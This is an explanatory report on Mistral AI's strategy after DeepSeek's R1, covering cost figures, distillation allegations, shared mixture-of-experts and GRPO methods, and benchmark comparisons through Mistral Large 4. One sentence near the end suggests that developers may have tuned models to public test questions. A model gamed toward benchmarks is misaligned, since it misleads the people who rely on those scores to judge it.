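# Mistral AI's response to DeepSeek and Chinese open-weight competition

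## What did DeepSeek release, and where did Mistral stand at the time?

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Since 2023 it has competed with much richer American firms by publishing models that anyone can download and by promising to build and run them cheaply. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company owned by a hedge fund, released R1, a downloadable model that came close to the best American systems, apparently at very low cost. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, welcomed it as a success for the approach Mistral had been promoting. By late 2026 Chinese developers were Mistral's main rivals in downloadable models.

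How much R1 strengthened Mistral's case depends partly on what DeepSeek's cost figure measured and partly on how open Mistral still was by then.

### The basic terms

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. If the developer lets anyone download and run those weights, the model is open-weight. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and users can only send it prompts and receive outputs (Goldman, 2025, *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*). Mistral and DeepSeek both call their open-weight models "open source". Critics reserve that term for releases that also disclose the training data, but Mistral and nearly all other open-weight developers don't disclose theirs. Apache 2.0 and the similar MIT licence let anyone use, change and sell a model, while other licences allow downloads but limit what people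 may do with the model.

Both companies have relied on a design called mixture of experts. Such a model contains many sub-networks and sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of them, which reduces computation. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) gives Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeek's V3 as examples.

A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Developers usually train one with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and the model learns to favour what scored well. A shortcut is distillation, where developers instead train a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one.

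### V3 and R1

DeepSeek had 143 employees when it released R1, according to *A "DeepSeek Moment"?* (Pajot, 2025), a memo for the French research institute Ifri. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also heads the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose money let DeepSeek focus on research without seeking profits.

DeepSeek (2024) announced V3 on 26 December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3 as the strongest open-weight model then available and as comparable to leading closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its introduction lists Mistral's models, along with those of Meta and the Chinese firm Alibaba, among the open families closing the gap with closed ones.

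R1, which is V3's base model with further training in reasoning, followed on 20 January 2025. Its training method interested researchers as much as the result did. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and simple programs checked whether the final answer was right and the layout followed instructions, without grading the reasoning. Training then favoured answers that scored above their group's average. On a mathematics competition for American high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so for R1 the team added examples of readable reasoning and more rounds of training.

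DeepSeek (2025) advertised R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1", a prominent American reasoning model at the time. DeepSeek's own results support this for mathematics and competitive programming. R1 scored 79.8% and o1 79.2% on the same mathematics competition, and their ratings on the programming site Codeforces were 2,029 and 2,061. R1 did much worse on a test of short factual questions, scoring 30.1% against o1's 47.0%. DeepSeek used o1 scores that OpenAI had reported, because it had difficulty accessing o1 from mainland China.

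DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and expressly allowed others to distil from it. It also released six smaller distilled models, which it made by training models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's own worked solutions.

Investors reacted a week later, on Monday 27 January, when the Nasdaq index fell 3.1% and the chipmaker Nvidia lost $593 billion of market value, a one-day record for any company on Wall Street, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Fortune (2025) put the drop in Nvidia's share price at 17% and reported a fall of over 19% for another chip company, Broadcom. Investors feared that cheap methods like DeepSeek's would reduce the need for Nvidia's most advanced chips. Much of the alarm came from a cost figure that had already been public for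 a month. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* recorded a gain of almost 9% for Nvidia on the Tuesday, so the shares recovered a little under half of their loss.

### What the $5.6 million covers

People usually attached that figure, often rounded to $6 million, to R1. It comes from the V3 report and concerns V3.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a weaker relative of the H100. Each trillion tokens of text took 3.7 days, or about 180,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip working for one hour). The main stage, called pre-training, used 14.8 trillion tokens and so took about 2.66 million GPU hours. DeepSeek assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour, which puts pre-training at about $5.3 million. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* repeats the multiplication and gets the same figure, but this checks only the arithmetic,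 because the hours and the speed are DeepSeek's own. Two smaller stages bring the total to $5.576 million.

The separate cost of training R1 became public only in September 2025, in the supplement to the team's peer-reviewed *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The team calculated this cost using the same assumed price.

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
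|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

Adding the two totals gives about $5.9 million for R1 and the model beneath it.

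DeepSeek disclosed the main omission in its V3 report, which excludes "prior research and ablation experiments" from its total. In an ablation, researchers remove or change one component to see what it contributes. The exclusion would also cover any failed runs on the way to the final design. DeepSeek says the final run itself went smoothly, with no need to go back to an earlier state. The R1 total also leaves out earlier work. The team first tried its methods on a smaller model using other chips, and the table has no line for those trials. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from an early model of the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours of post-training look far too few to include making that model.

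A count of GPU hours also leaves out other costs. Pajot points to payroll and infrastructure, noting that DeepSeek owns its data centres, so the $2 rent is notional, and that the company had to buy the chips before it could use them. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, compares the $6 million headline figure to quoting one part from a bill of materials as the price of the whole product, and puts DeepSeek's hardware spending over its history well above $500 million. Pajot mentions a higher figure, $1.6 billion of investment, but cites SemiAnalysis for it, so the two numbers are not independent evidence.

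Both of the large figures overstate the cost of V3, because a company uses its chips for all its experiments and customers, not just one model. The $5.6 million is roughly what it would cost to repeat the final run for someone who already had the recipe, the data and the engineers, and who could rent the chips at $2 an hour. It doesn't show how much money it would take to start a company like DeepSeek or Mistral. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* compares that figure, plus R1's $294,000, with the tens of millions of dollars that rival models are thought to have cost. The comparison is fair if the rival estimates also cover only the final run.

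### The claim that DeepSeek copied

American officials and companies soon offered another explanation for the low cost. On 28 January 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge from OpenAI's models. The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson said only that the company was reviewing indications of distillation (Axios, *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output*, 2025). Distillation is common, but OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to build competing models.

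DeepSeek's answer came with the peer-reviewed paper. Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They conceded that V3's base model may have picked up some of those models' knowledge indirectly, because it was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, and some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure, but thought that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work showed DeepSeek's recipe to be good enough without OpenAI's outputs. His point is a good one, but it addresses whether DeepSeek needed to distil OpenAI's models, not whether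 it did. DeepSeek has not published the training data that might settle the matter.

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still distilling American models and had found new ways to hide it, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In a joint advisory that September on distillation by Chinese developers, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) stated as fact that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns since at least 2024, targeting reasoning and other abilities, to train both V3 and R1. That is hard to reconcile with what DeepSeek told the referees. If the agencies are right, some of the quality of both models came from work that American companies had paid for, which DeepSeek's $5.9 million figure also leaves out.

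### Mistral in January 2025

Mensch and two other researchers, with backgrounds at Google DeepMind and Meta, started Mistral in early 2023. They raised $113 million before they had a product, which Goldman calls the largest seed round in European history. Mistral released its first model, the small Mistral 7B, in September 2023 and the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8x7B that December, both with open weights under Apache 2.0. Mixtral won wide praise for its design and performance. From early on, Mensch also pitched Mistral as able to run models more cheaply than its rivals.

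By the time R1 appeared, Mistral had raised about $1 billion, a very large sum for a European start-up. About €600 million of this came from a 2024 round that valued the company at €5.8 billion (about $6 billion). However, OpenAI had raised $18 billion by March 2025 and Anthropic $8 billion, and both were backed by technology giants that could supply chips. Mistral had no such backer. It was much closer to DeepSeek in headcount, with 200 employees that March, 60 of them researchers.

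Mistral's record on openness had become mixed. In February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft and, on the same day, a closed model called Mistral Large, its strongest at the time, which Microsoft offered through its Azure cloud. Critics said the company had abandoned its open-source ethos. Mistral released the weights of a successor, Mistral Large 2, in July 2024, but under the Mistral Research License, which allows research use and requires a separate agreement for commercial use. It kept releasing smaller models under Apache 2.0 and earned money from the premium ones. In January 2025, a business could therefore download DeepSeek's best model and sell a service built on it without asking permission, but needed a contract to do the same with Mistral's.

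Mensch took questions about Mistral's money and independence at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January, the day after R1's release and six days before the market fell. *French AI champion Mistral isn't for sale, CEO Mensch says* (Berthelot and Lacqua, 2025) reports that Mensch told Bloomberg Television that Mistral was "not for sale" and that a stock-market listing was "of course" the plan. Mensch also said that the company had plenty of money but might need more to compete with larger rivals. Two months later Mensch told Goldman that a listing was the natural path for a company that wanted to stay independent, but that Mistral was not pursuing one yet.

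## How did Mistral present DeepSeek's success in early 2025, and was it a vindication?

Mensch and his colleagues greeted R1 as good news for everyone who builds on open models, including Mistral. They spoke about DeepSeek at least five times between January and March 2025, and did not claim in any of those remarks that it had vindicated Mistral. Others could easily draw that conclusion because DeepSeek's story sounded so much like Mistral's sales pitch, and the conclusion is partly right. R1 was good evidence that a company could get close to the best American systems without the budget of an American lab, but much weaker evidence that Mistral could do the same or make money from it.

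### What Mistral said

Mistral was promoting its frugality well before R1. Contrary Research quotes Mensch as saying in February 2024, "we want to be the most capital-efficient company in the world of AI". At Davos in January 2025, Mensch told the Financial Times that Mistral had built nearly state-of-the-art models with a hundredth of its American competitors' computing power. The French news site TF1 Info repeated the claim in *Qu'est-ce que Mistral AI, cette start-up française qui rivalise avec les géants* (2025). Outsiders can't check the ratio, because the leading American developers don't publish how much computing they use.

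Mistral announced a new model on 30 January, ten days after R1's release. The announcement, Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3* (2025), calls R1 "a great and complementary piece of open-source technology". Small 3 was complementary to R1 in both its design and its training. It has 24 billion parameters, and Mistral designed it to answer quickly and to run on a single graphics card or a good laptop. Mistral had trained it without reinforcement learning or synthetic data (text that other models write), so it was at an earlier stage of production than R1, and developers could add reasoning to it themselves. "Complementary" was also a tactful word, since Mistral had no reasoning model of its own to compete with R1. Mistral promised models with "boosted reasoning capabilities in the coming weeks".

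In the same announcement, Mistral said it was "renewing our commitment" to Apache 2.0 for its general-purpose models, presumably meaning a return to the licence of its first models. It would move away from the more restrictive Mistral Research License "progressively", with no date given, and would keep selling specialised commercial models alongside the free ones. In *Mistral Small 3*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) singled out the licence as important. A business could now build on Small 3 and sell the result without a contract, as it already could with R1. Mistral did not give DeepSeek as a reason for the change, though the timing suggests a response to it.

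AFP's *France's Mistral hails DeepSeek's AI model* (2025) reported Mistral's compliment to DeepSeek and added a comparison that Mistral had not made. AFP wrote that Mistral had won praise for matching American models at a fraction of the cost, and that DeepSeek now claimed a similar feat. AFP was a Mistral partner and had agreed in mid-January to let Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, draw on its articles.

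Mensch took more of the credit on 6 February, the day Mistral launched a mobile app for Le Chat. Loeve (2025) reports in the Reuters article *French startup Mistral rolls out app in escalating AI race* that Mensch knew DeepSeek well and was not surprised by its advance. "DeepSeek is something we've been waiting for," he said. He also said that DeepSeek had benefited from technology Mistral shared in 2023, without specifying which, and that Mistral in turn gains from any new open technology because it builds products on it.

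Mensch made the most direct comparison in an interview with Business Insider, calling DeepSeek "the Mistral of China". He also spoke of an open-source "flywheel" and said of the money needed to compete, "It doesn't take $100 billion." *Mistral CEO calls DeepSeek's success a win for the open-source ecosystem* (Adebayo, 2025) covered the interview on 16 February.

Mensch explained the flywheel more fully in March, in *Jensen Huang, Anjney Midha and Arthur Mensch on Winning the Global AI Race* (2025), a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to a Chinese translation of the conversation, Roger's Note's *Nvidia CEO 黃仁勳和Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch 談如何贏得全球人工智慧競賽* (2025), he said that AI laboratories in the 2010s built on what the others published, and progress sped up. That habit faded after OpenAI's first large language models, he said, and he and his co-founders started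 Mistral to revive it. In his telling, Mistral began releasing models, Meta followed, and then Chinese companies such as DeepSeek released models that he freely granted were stronger, to everyone's benefit. He was wrong about the order, since Meta published its first Llama model in February 2023, seven months before Mistral released anything.

Mensch was more competitive when he spoke to the Wall Street Journal at a trade fair in Barcelona on 7 March. According to PYMNTS's *Mistral AI CEO Arthur Mensch* (2025), he described open source as "different companies that are building on top of one another" and said that Mistral's next models would beat DeepSeek's latest. Investing.com's summary of the same interview, *Mistral AI to launch models surpassing DeepSeek, leveraging open source* (2025), is more cautious, reporting that he promised "very strong models" that could do so. It also reports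 that he saw DeepSeek as a contributor to open source rather than a competitor, and thought that no start-up could stay on top for long.

Two weeks later, at an Nvidia conference, Mensch gave the interview that Goldman presented as a renewed focus on open source "to compete with China's DeepSeek". Those words are Goldman's. Mensch said of Mistral, "It's as open as you can be." He said the company shared its weights, the code to run them and many of its findings, but kept some trade secrets because it needed something to sell.

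### The argument for vindication

Mensch never laid these remarks out as an argument, but together they suggest one:

1. A laboratory with modest means matched the leaders.
2. It did so through efficiency and shared research.
3. Mistral works the same way.
4. So Mistral's approach is sound.

DeepSeek's resources were modest by OpenAI's standards but not by Mistral's. SemiAnalysis reports that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, invested in 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before American export controls. It estimates that DeepSeek spent over $500 million on hardware, about half of all the money Mistral had raised. Semafor's *European AI firms encouraged by DeepSeek in scramble to catch up* (2025) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and argued that DeepSeek's resources were not far below those of American companies. Amodei was defending the export controls,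 so he had a reason to make DeepSeek look well supplied.

None of this contradicts Mensch's remark about $100 billion, because even the highest estimate of DeepSeek's investment, $1.6 billion, is less than 2% of that. But $100 billion is a weak point of comparison, since OpenAI had raised only $18 billion by that March. A fairer version of the first claim is that a company with roughly Mistral's resources had matched the leaders in mathematics and programming. That version is less dramatic than the story of the $6 million model but more useful to Mistral.

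The claim that shared research helped DeepSeek has good support. Pajot regards R1 as an optimisation of existing technology rather than a breakthrough, though he accepts that its efficiency gains appear real. If so, DeepSeek relied a good deal on methods that others had already developed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in a post quoted by PYMNTS that DeepSeek had benefited from open research and that everyone could now benefit from DeepSeek's. Meta also released open-weight models, so LeCun was hardly a neutral judge. An advantage based on shared methods also doesn't stay with one company for long. Pajot points out that others could replicate this kind of optimisation, which is why American companies were studying R1 so closely.

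Many people then inferred that AI would need less computing power. Mahdi Yahya, founder of Ori, a British company that sells cloud computing for AI, told Semafor that this was "completely overblown" because the reinforcement learning behind R1 is very demanding. Figures that DeepSeek published later don't support that reason, since R1's training took only about 5% as many GPU hours as V3's. But his conclusion looks sounder, because developers can use a more efficient method to train a better model on the same chips, and cheaper models attract more use. SemiAnalysis thought that DeepSeek's models had already increased demand enough to affect the price of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

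Anjney Midha, an Andreessen Horowitz partner who sits on Mistral's board, expected demand for chips to continue. In TechCrunch's *Mistral board member and a16z VC Anjney Midha says DeepSeek won't stop*, he says that Mistral still needed its billion dollars. The company could study DeepSeek's improvements, "internalize them, and then throw a billion dollars at it", getting ten times as much from the same chips. Midha also ran a program that supplied Nvidia chips to his firm's start-ups, and he had more requests than he could meet.

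This is a sensible plan for Mistral, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that frugality wins. If every developer adopts the same efficient methods, the advantage goes back to those with the most chips. Midha answered that Mistral only needed more computing power than other open developers, and that it already had the most. The second claim can't have been right, because Meta also released its weights and, according to the same TechCrunch article, planned $60 billion of capital spending in 2025.

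The third claim, that Mistral works the same way as DeepSeek, is true of its general approach. Both companies had published mixture-of-experts models with open weights, and both tried to use each chip more efficiently. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told VentureBeat that Small 3 had needed 8 trillion tokens of training text, while comparable models used 15 trillion (*Mistral Small 3 brings open-source AI to the masses*). He credited better optimisation, the process that adjusts a model's weights during training.

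A rough calculation puts the two companies' efforts side by side. Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

- Small 3: 6 × 24 billion × 8 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations
- DeepSeek V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Small 3 took around a third of V3's computation. But Mistral compared it with Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini, while DeepSeek had compared V3 with the larger and more expensive GPT-4o. Mistral had shown that it could make a good small model with relatively little computation, but DeepSeek had done something harder. DeepSeek had also used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, a step Mistral left out of Small 3. Lample presented the omission as an advantage, because it avoided biases that might be difficult to detect later.

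The companies also funded their work differently. DeepSeek could rely on High-Flyer for money, whereas Mistral needed paying customers, so it kept some of its models closed. DeepSeek's success therefore supports Mistral's view that a small team with open weights can get near the frontier, but it provides very little evidence about whether such a team can support itself financially.

Other Europeans welcomed the technical lesson. Muj Choudhery, co-founder of the British company RocketPhone.ai, told Semafor that European start-ups had always been good at focused, efficient products and that DeepSeek's success left room for companies without huge capital. Zoi Roupakia, who researches AI policy at the University of Cambridge, said that computing scale was not the only source of leadership, but that countries like Britain still had to balance infrastructure with innovation. Pajot's conclusion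 was less flattering to Mistral. He wrote that "DeepSeek has positioned itself where European players should have," which suggests that the approach was right but a Chinese company had carried it out better.

### The case that DeepSeek hurt Mistral

Mistral's original pitch to investors rested on rare talent. Its founders were among the few people who knew how to build a top model. In Sifted's *DeepSeek rewrote the AI rulebook. What will Mistral do next?* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, says that DeepSeek had shown the skill to be common, with many teams now able to do it. The French entrepreneur Tariq Krim told Sifted that this undid Mistral's whole value proposition, and that the company would have to stand out through products when it didn't even have a mobile app. (The app arrived six days after the article.)

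William Falcon, who runs the AI development company Lightning AI, thought that DeepSeek's success cast doubt on the valuations of model builders generally. He told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI and Anthropic at least had billions in revenue, while start-ups like Mistral and Canada's Cohere were "going to be the ones impacted the most by this".

Mistral's own people accepted much of the premise. Lample told VentureBeat that models were likely to become "kind of a commodity", and Mensch conceded in Barcelona that any lead is brief. A company that believes both can't expect to keep making money by having the best model. Mistral could no longer claim to have even the best open model, because R1 was free and stronger than anything it had released.

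These doubts predated R1, but R1 made them worse. Four days before its release, Rojas (2025) asked in *Does Mistral—the French AI underdog—have what it takes* whether the company could take on the American giants. On 27 January, the day the market fell, Fortune (2025) reported widespread speculation among venture capitalists that Mistral was a takeover target. Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, an adviser who helped found the company, vehemently denied it.

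Mensch therefore had strong commercial reasons to describe DeepSeek as a fellow contributor. If DeepSeek was "the Mistral of China", investors could think of Mistral as the DeepSeek of Europe and would be less likely to raise the embarrassing question of why Mistral hadn't built R1 itself. Mensch told the Wall Street Journal that Mistral would look for more money within two years, though he was in no hurry. The others on the March podcast also had an interest in Mistral's success. Midha represented one of its investors, and Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which had invested in Mistral and sold it chips. All three would have had reason to say what they did whether or not it was true.

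### Mistral's answer

Mistral declined to comment for Sifted's article, but one of its investors, Antoine Moyroud of Lightspeed Venture Partners, said that it was pursuing a different market from DeepSeek, serving businesses rather than consumers. Mistral's customers included the bank BNP Paribas, the insurer Axa and the French defence ministry. Moyroud couldn't see DeepSeek building the engineering to run its models safely for such clients at large scale. He also rejected any suggestion that Mistral would follow Aleph Alpha, a German developer that had already stopped competing on models and turned to selling software around them.

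Mensch and Lample made a similar case. Lample said that many customers wanted models on their own premises so that critical services wouldn't depend on systems they couldn't fully control. By March, Sifted's *Mistral CEO rules out IPO for now, doubles down on open-source* (2025) was describing customisation and privacy as the company's main selling points against richer rivals. Mensch told Goldman that revenue had grown 25-fold in a year, without giving the starting figure, and that European companies wanted a partner "independent of geopolitical tensions". At the Paris AI summit in February, Mistral had answered its doubters with what French Tech Journal's *From Code to Commerce* called "a flood of business deals".

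The customers were real, and Callum Stewart of the investment bank GP Bullhound, which had no stake in Mistral, also thought DeepSeek might help the company. If Mistral used DeepSeek's methods to make cheaper models, it could win over the many businesses that test AI and then drop it because of the cost. Stewart expected companies to be wary of using Chinese models directly. Pajot gives two reasons for caution. DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China, though this doesn't affect a business that runs the downloaded model on its own computers. The model's answers on subjects such as Tiananmen and Taiwan also follow the Chinese government's line, and this can happen even in the downloaded version.

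Moyroud's argument about deployment was weaker, because DeepSeek didn't need to do that engineering itself when its licence allowed anyone else to do it. By the end of January, Microsoft was offering R1 through its Azure cloud, and Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, told TechCrunch that his start-up Gloo was building its chat services on its own copy of R1.

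## Have Mistral and the Chinese labs built on each other, and whose open models are stronger?

Mistral and DeepSeek both publish papers about their methods, so outsiders can check much of Mensch's claim that open-source companies build on one another. There is much stronger evidence that Mistral learned from DeepSeek than that DeepSeek learned from Mistral. Chinese companies had the strongest open-weight models for most of 2026, though Mistral's latest flagship has caught up with them in coding.

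### Two designs from January 2024

Mensch said in February 2025 that DeepSeek had benefited from technology Mistral shared in 2023. The most likely candidate is the mixture-of-experts design of Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released that December. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024) described the design the following month, and *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) described DeepSeek's own version the same month.

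Mixtral has the same structure as the earlier Mistral 7B, except that each layer contains eight feedforward blocks (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) instead of one. These are the experts. A small network called a router picks two of them for each token and combines their outputs:

MoE(x) = G₁(x)·E₁(x) + G₂(x)·E₂(x) + … + G₈(x)·E₈(x)

Here x is the token's current representation, Eᵢ(x) is expert i's output for x, and Gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives that expert. Six of the eight weights are zero, so the computer can skip those experts. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active, according to *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026). The total is less than eight times seven billion because the experts share the rest of the model.

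DeepSeek's design uses smaller experts than Mixtral's and more of them at a time. Mixtral's router picks two of eight experts, which allows 28 combinations. Splitting each expert in half and using four of the sixteen halves would take about the same computation but allow 1,820 combinations. DeepSeek also added shared experts, which process every token, so that the other experts don't all have to learn the same general knowledge. DeepSeek's 16-billion-parameter model with this design performed about as well as its earlier 7B model and Meta's Llama 2 7B, with about 40% of the computation.

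This design probably did not come from Mixtral. Mixtral had been available for only about a month, and DeepSeek had already trained models with 2 billion and 16 billion parameters and started on one with 145 billion. The mixture-of-experts idea is also much older than either company. Mixtral may have encouraged DeepSeek by showing that an open-weight model of this kind could match GPT-3.5, but V3 and R1 use DeepSeek's own version of the design.

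### What Mistral took from DeepSeek

Mistral's later models look more like DeepSeek's than like Mixtral. The table gives each model's active share (active parameters divided by total parameters). It also includes two other Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-5, whose sizes come from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
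|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6.1% |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% |

Mistral (2025) announced Large 3 that December. It was the company's first mixture-of-experts model since the Mixtral series, and its total size is within 1% of V3's. This similarity suggests that Mistral used V3 as a template but doesn't prove it.

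The structure of Large 4 is better evidence. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, reports that the model sends each token through 4 of 128 experts plus a shared one. A large pool of experts and a shared expert are both features of DeepSeek's 2024 design, and Mixtral had neither. According to Maier, some reports put Large 4's active parameters at 52 billion instead of 49 billion because they include the layers that convert text into numbers and back.

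Mistral has most clearly built on DeepSeek's work in how it trains models to reason. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which favours answers that score above their group's average. An older method, PPO, needs a second model, called a critic, to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the computation needed to run a critic. For example, if a model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only one is right, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the right answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong answer is 0.25 below.

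Mistral used a modified form of GRPO for its first reasoning models, which it described in *Magistral* (2025) that June. The standard method penalises a model for moving too far from a saved copy of itself. Mistral's researchers found that the model moved a long way regardless, so they dropped the penalty, which saved computation. They also relaxed a limit on how far training could raise the probability of unusual steps, because such steps are sometimes useful. Some of these changes built on other groups' adaptations of GRPO. The team rewarded answers for correct format, length and language as well as for mathematics and code. R1-Zero had mixed Chinese and English, which showed why language might need its own reward.

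*Ministral 3* (2026), a paper on Mistral's small models, cites DeepSeek for GRPO and follows the Magistral recipe in two stages, first on mathematics, code and questions about images, then on general conversation. Because general conversation has no single right answer to check, another language model grades each answer against a checklist, and the reward is the fraction of items the answer satisfies.

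This is the "flywheel" Mensch described in 2025. DeepSeek published a method, and Mistral adapted it and published the changes. This also fits Midha's advice that Mistral should absorb DeepSeek's improvements. But using DeepSeek's method didn't make Mistral especially quick. In January 2025 it promised better reasoning "in the coming weeks", and Magistral took more than four months.

### The promise to beat DeepSeek

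Mistral promised in March 2025 to beat DeepSeek's latest model, and Large 3 was its first open-weight model that could fairly test that promise. Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia chips and released it under Apache 2.0. heise online's *Mistral 3* reports that Large 3 beat DeepSeek V3.1 on some benchmarks but scored 1,418 on LM Arena, where users choose between two anonymous answers, against 1,423 for the newer DeepSeek V3.2. A five-point lead means users would prefer the leading model about 50.7% of the time, which is practically a tie.

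However, Large 3 answered without working through intermediate steps first, while the best Chinese models could reason. Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Mistral Large 3* rated Large 3 below average even among non-reasoning open-weight models of similar size. Mistral had not kept its promise by the end of 2025.

At Davos in January 2026, Mensch called the idea that China was behind in AI a "fairy tale". He was right about open-weight models, where Mistral was behind the Chinese labs. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines several tests into its Intelligence Index. GLM-5 became the leading open-weight model on that index in February. By the end of April, the company's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) showed Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro tied for first among open-weight models at 54, with DeepSeek V4 Pro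 at 52. In June, its *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) ranked Chinese models in the top four places. DeepSeek V4 Pro was seven points behind GLM-5.2, so beating DeepSeek would no longer have been enough to put Mistral first.

If Mensch meant AI as a whole, "fairy tale" was an exaggeration. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 60 in April, six points more than the best Chinese open-weight models. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60% of it used private test questions or answers, and the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. The new tests may be harder, or developers may have tuned their models to the old public ones, so the wider gap doesn't mean that open models got worse. On the new index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet available, scored 46.

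### Mistral Large 4

Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and the weights of an improved version on 29 October. Mistral says it trained the model from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Training took about two months, according to *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. That is roughly 5.5 million GPU hours (3,800 chips × 24 hours × 60 days), about twice what DeepSeek reported for V3, and on much more powerful chips. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, still told Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, that the cluster was "a fraction of what all the competitors use".

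The preview scored 38 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, one point below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, Downing (2026) also places it behind models from Xiaomi, Z.ai and Moonshot. Based on this score, Artificial Analysis announced that France now had the most intelligent model outside the United States and China. Mistral said in its announcement that Large 4 significantly outperformed any open-weight model from the US or Europe. Maier points out that this comparison leaves out the strongest open models, which are Chinese.

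Cost was a more awkward problem because Mistral had sold itself on efficiency. Nolan reports that Artificial Analysis found the preview more than four times as expensive per task as open models of similar intelligence. *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026), published in the French trade publication LeMagIT, called its running cost the model's biggest flaw.

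Large 4 did better with human judges. Mistral ran a blind test with the data company Surge AI in which professional annotators rated the quality of the models' code from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 5 came first with 4.22. The Large 4 preview scored 3.74, ahead of GLM-5.3 (3.60), Kimi K3 (3.59) and GLM-5.2 (3.40). Mistral left DeepSeek out of that test but included it in a second one after the final release, in which annotators chose between pairs of answers. They preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 and to Kimi K3 64% of the time, and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56% of the time. They preferred it to Claude Opus 5.5 only 22% of the time. These results are the best evidence that people like Large 4's code, but Mistral chose the opponents and published the results itself.

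### Three more weeks of training

Mistral attributed the final version's improvements to three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The table compares the two versions with Chinese rivals. Mistral published most of these figures in its release announcement, but outside organisations designed the tests. The CyberGym scores for the final version and its rivals come from a Mistral chart in Stanciuc (2026), *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

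| Test | Large 4 preview | Large 4 final | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding in a terminal) | 28% | 41% | 40% | 31% | 21% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (code good enough to merge) | – | 19.7% | 17.8% | 19.3% | 17.3% |
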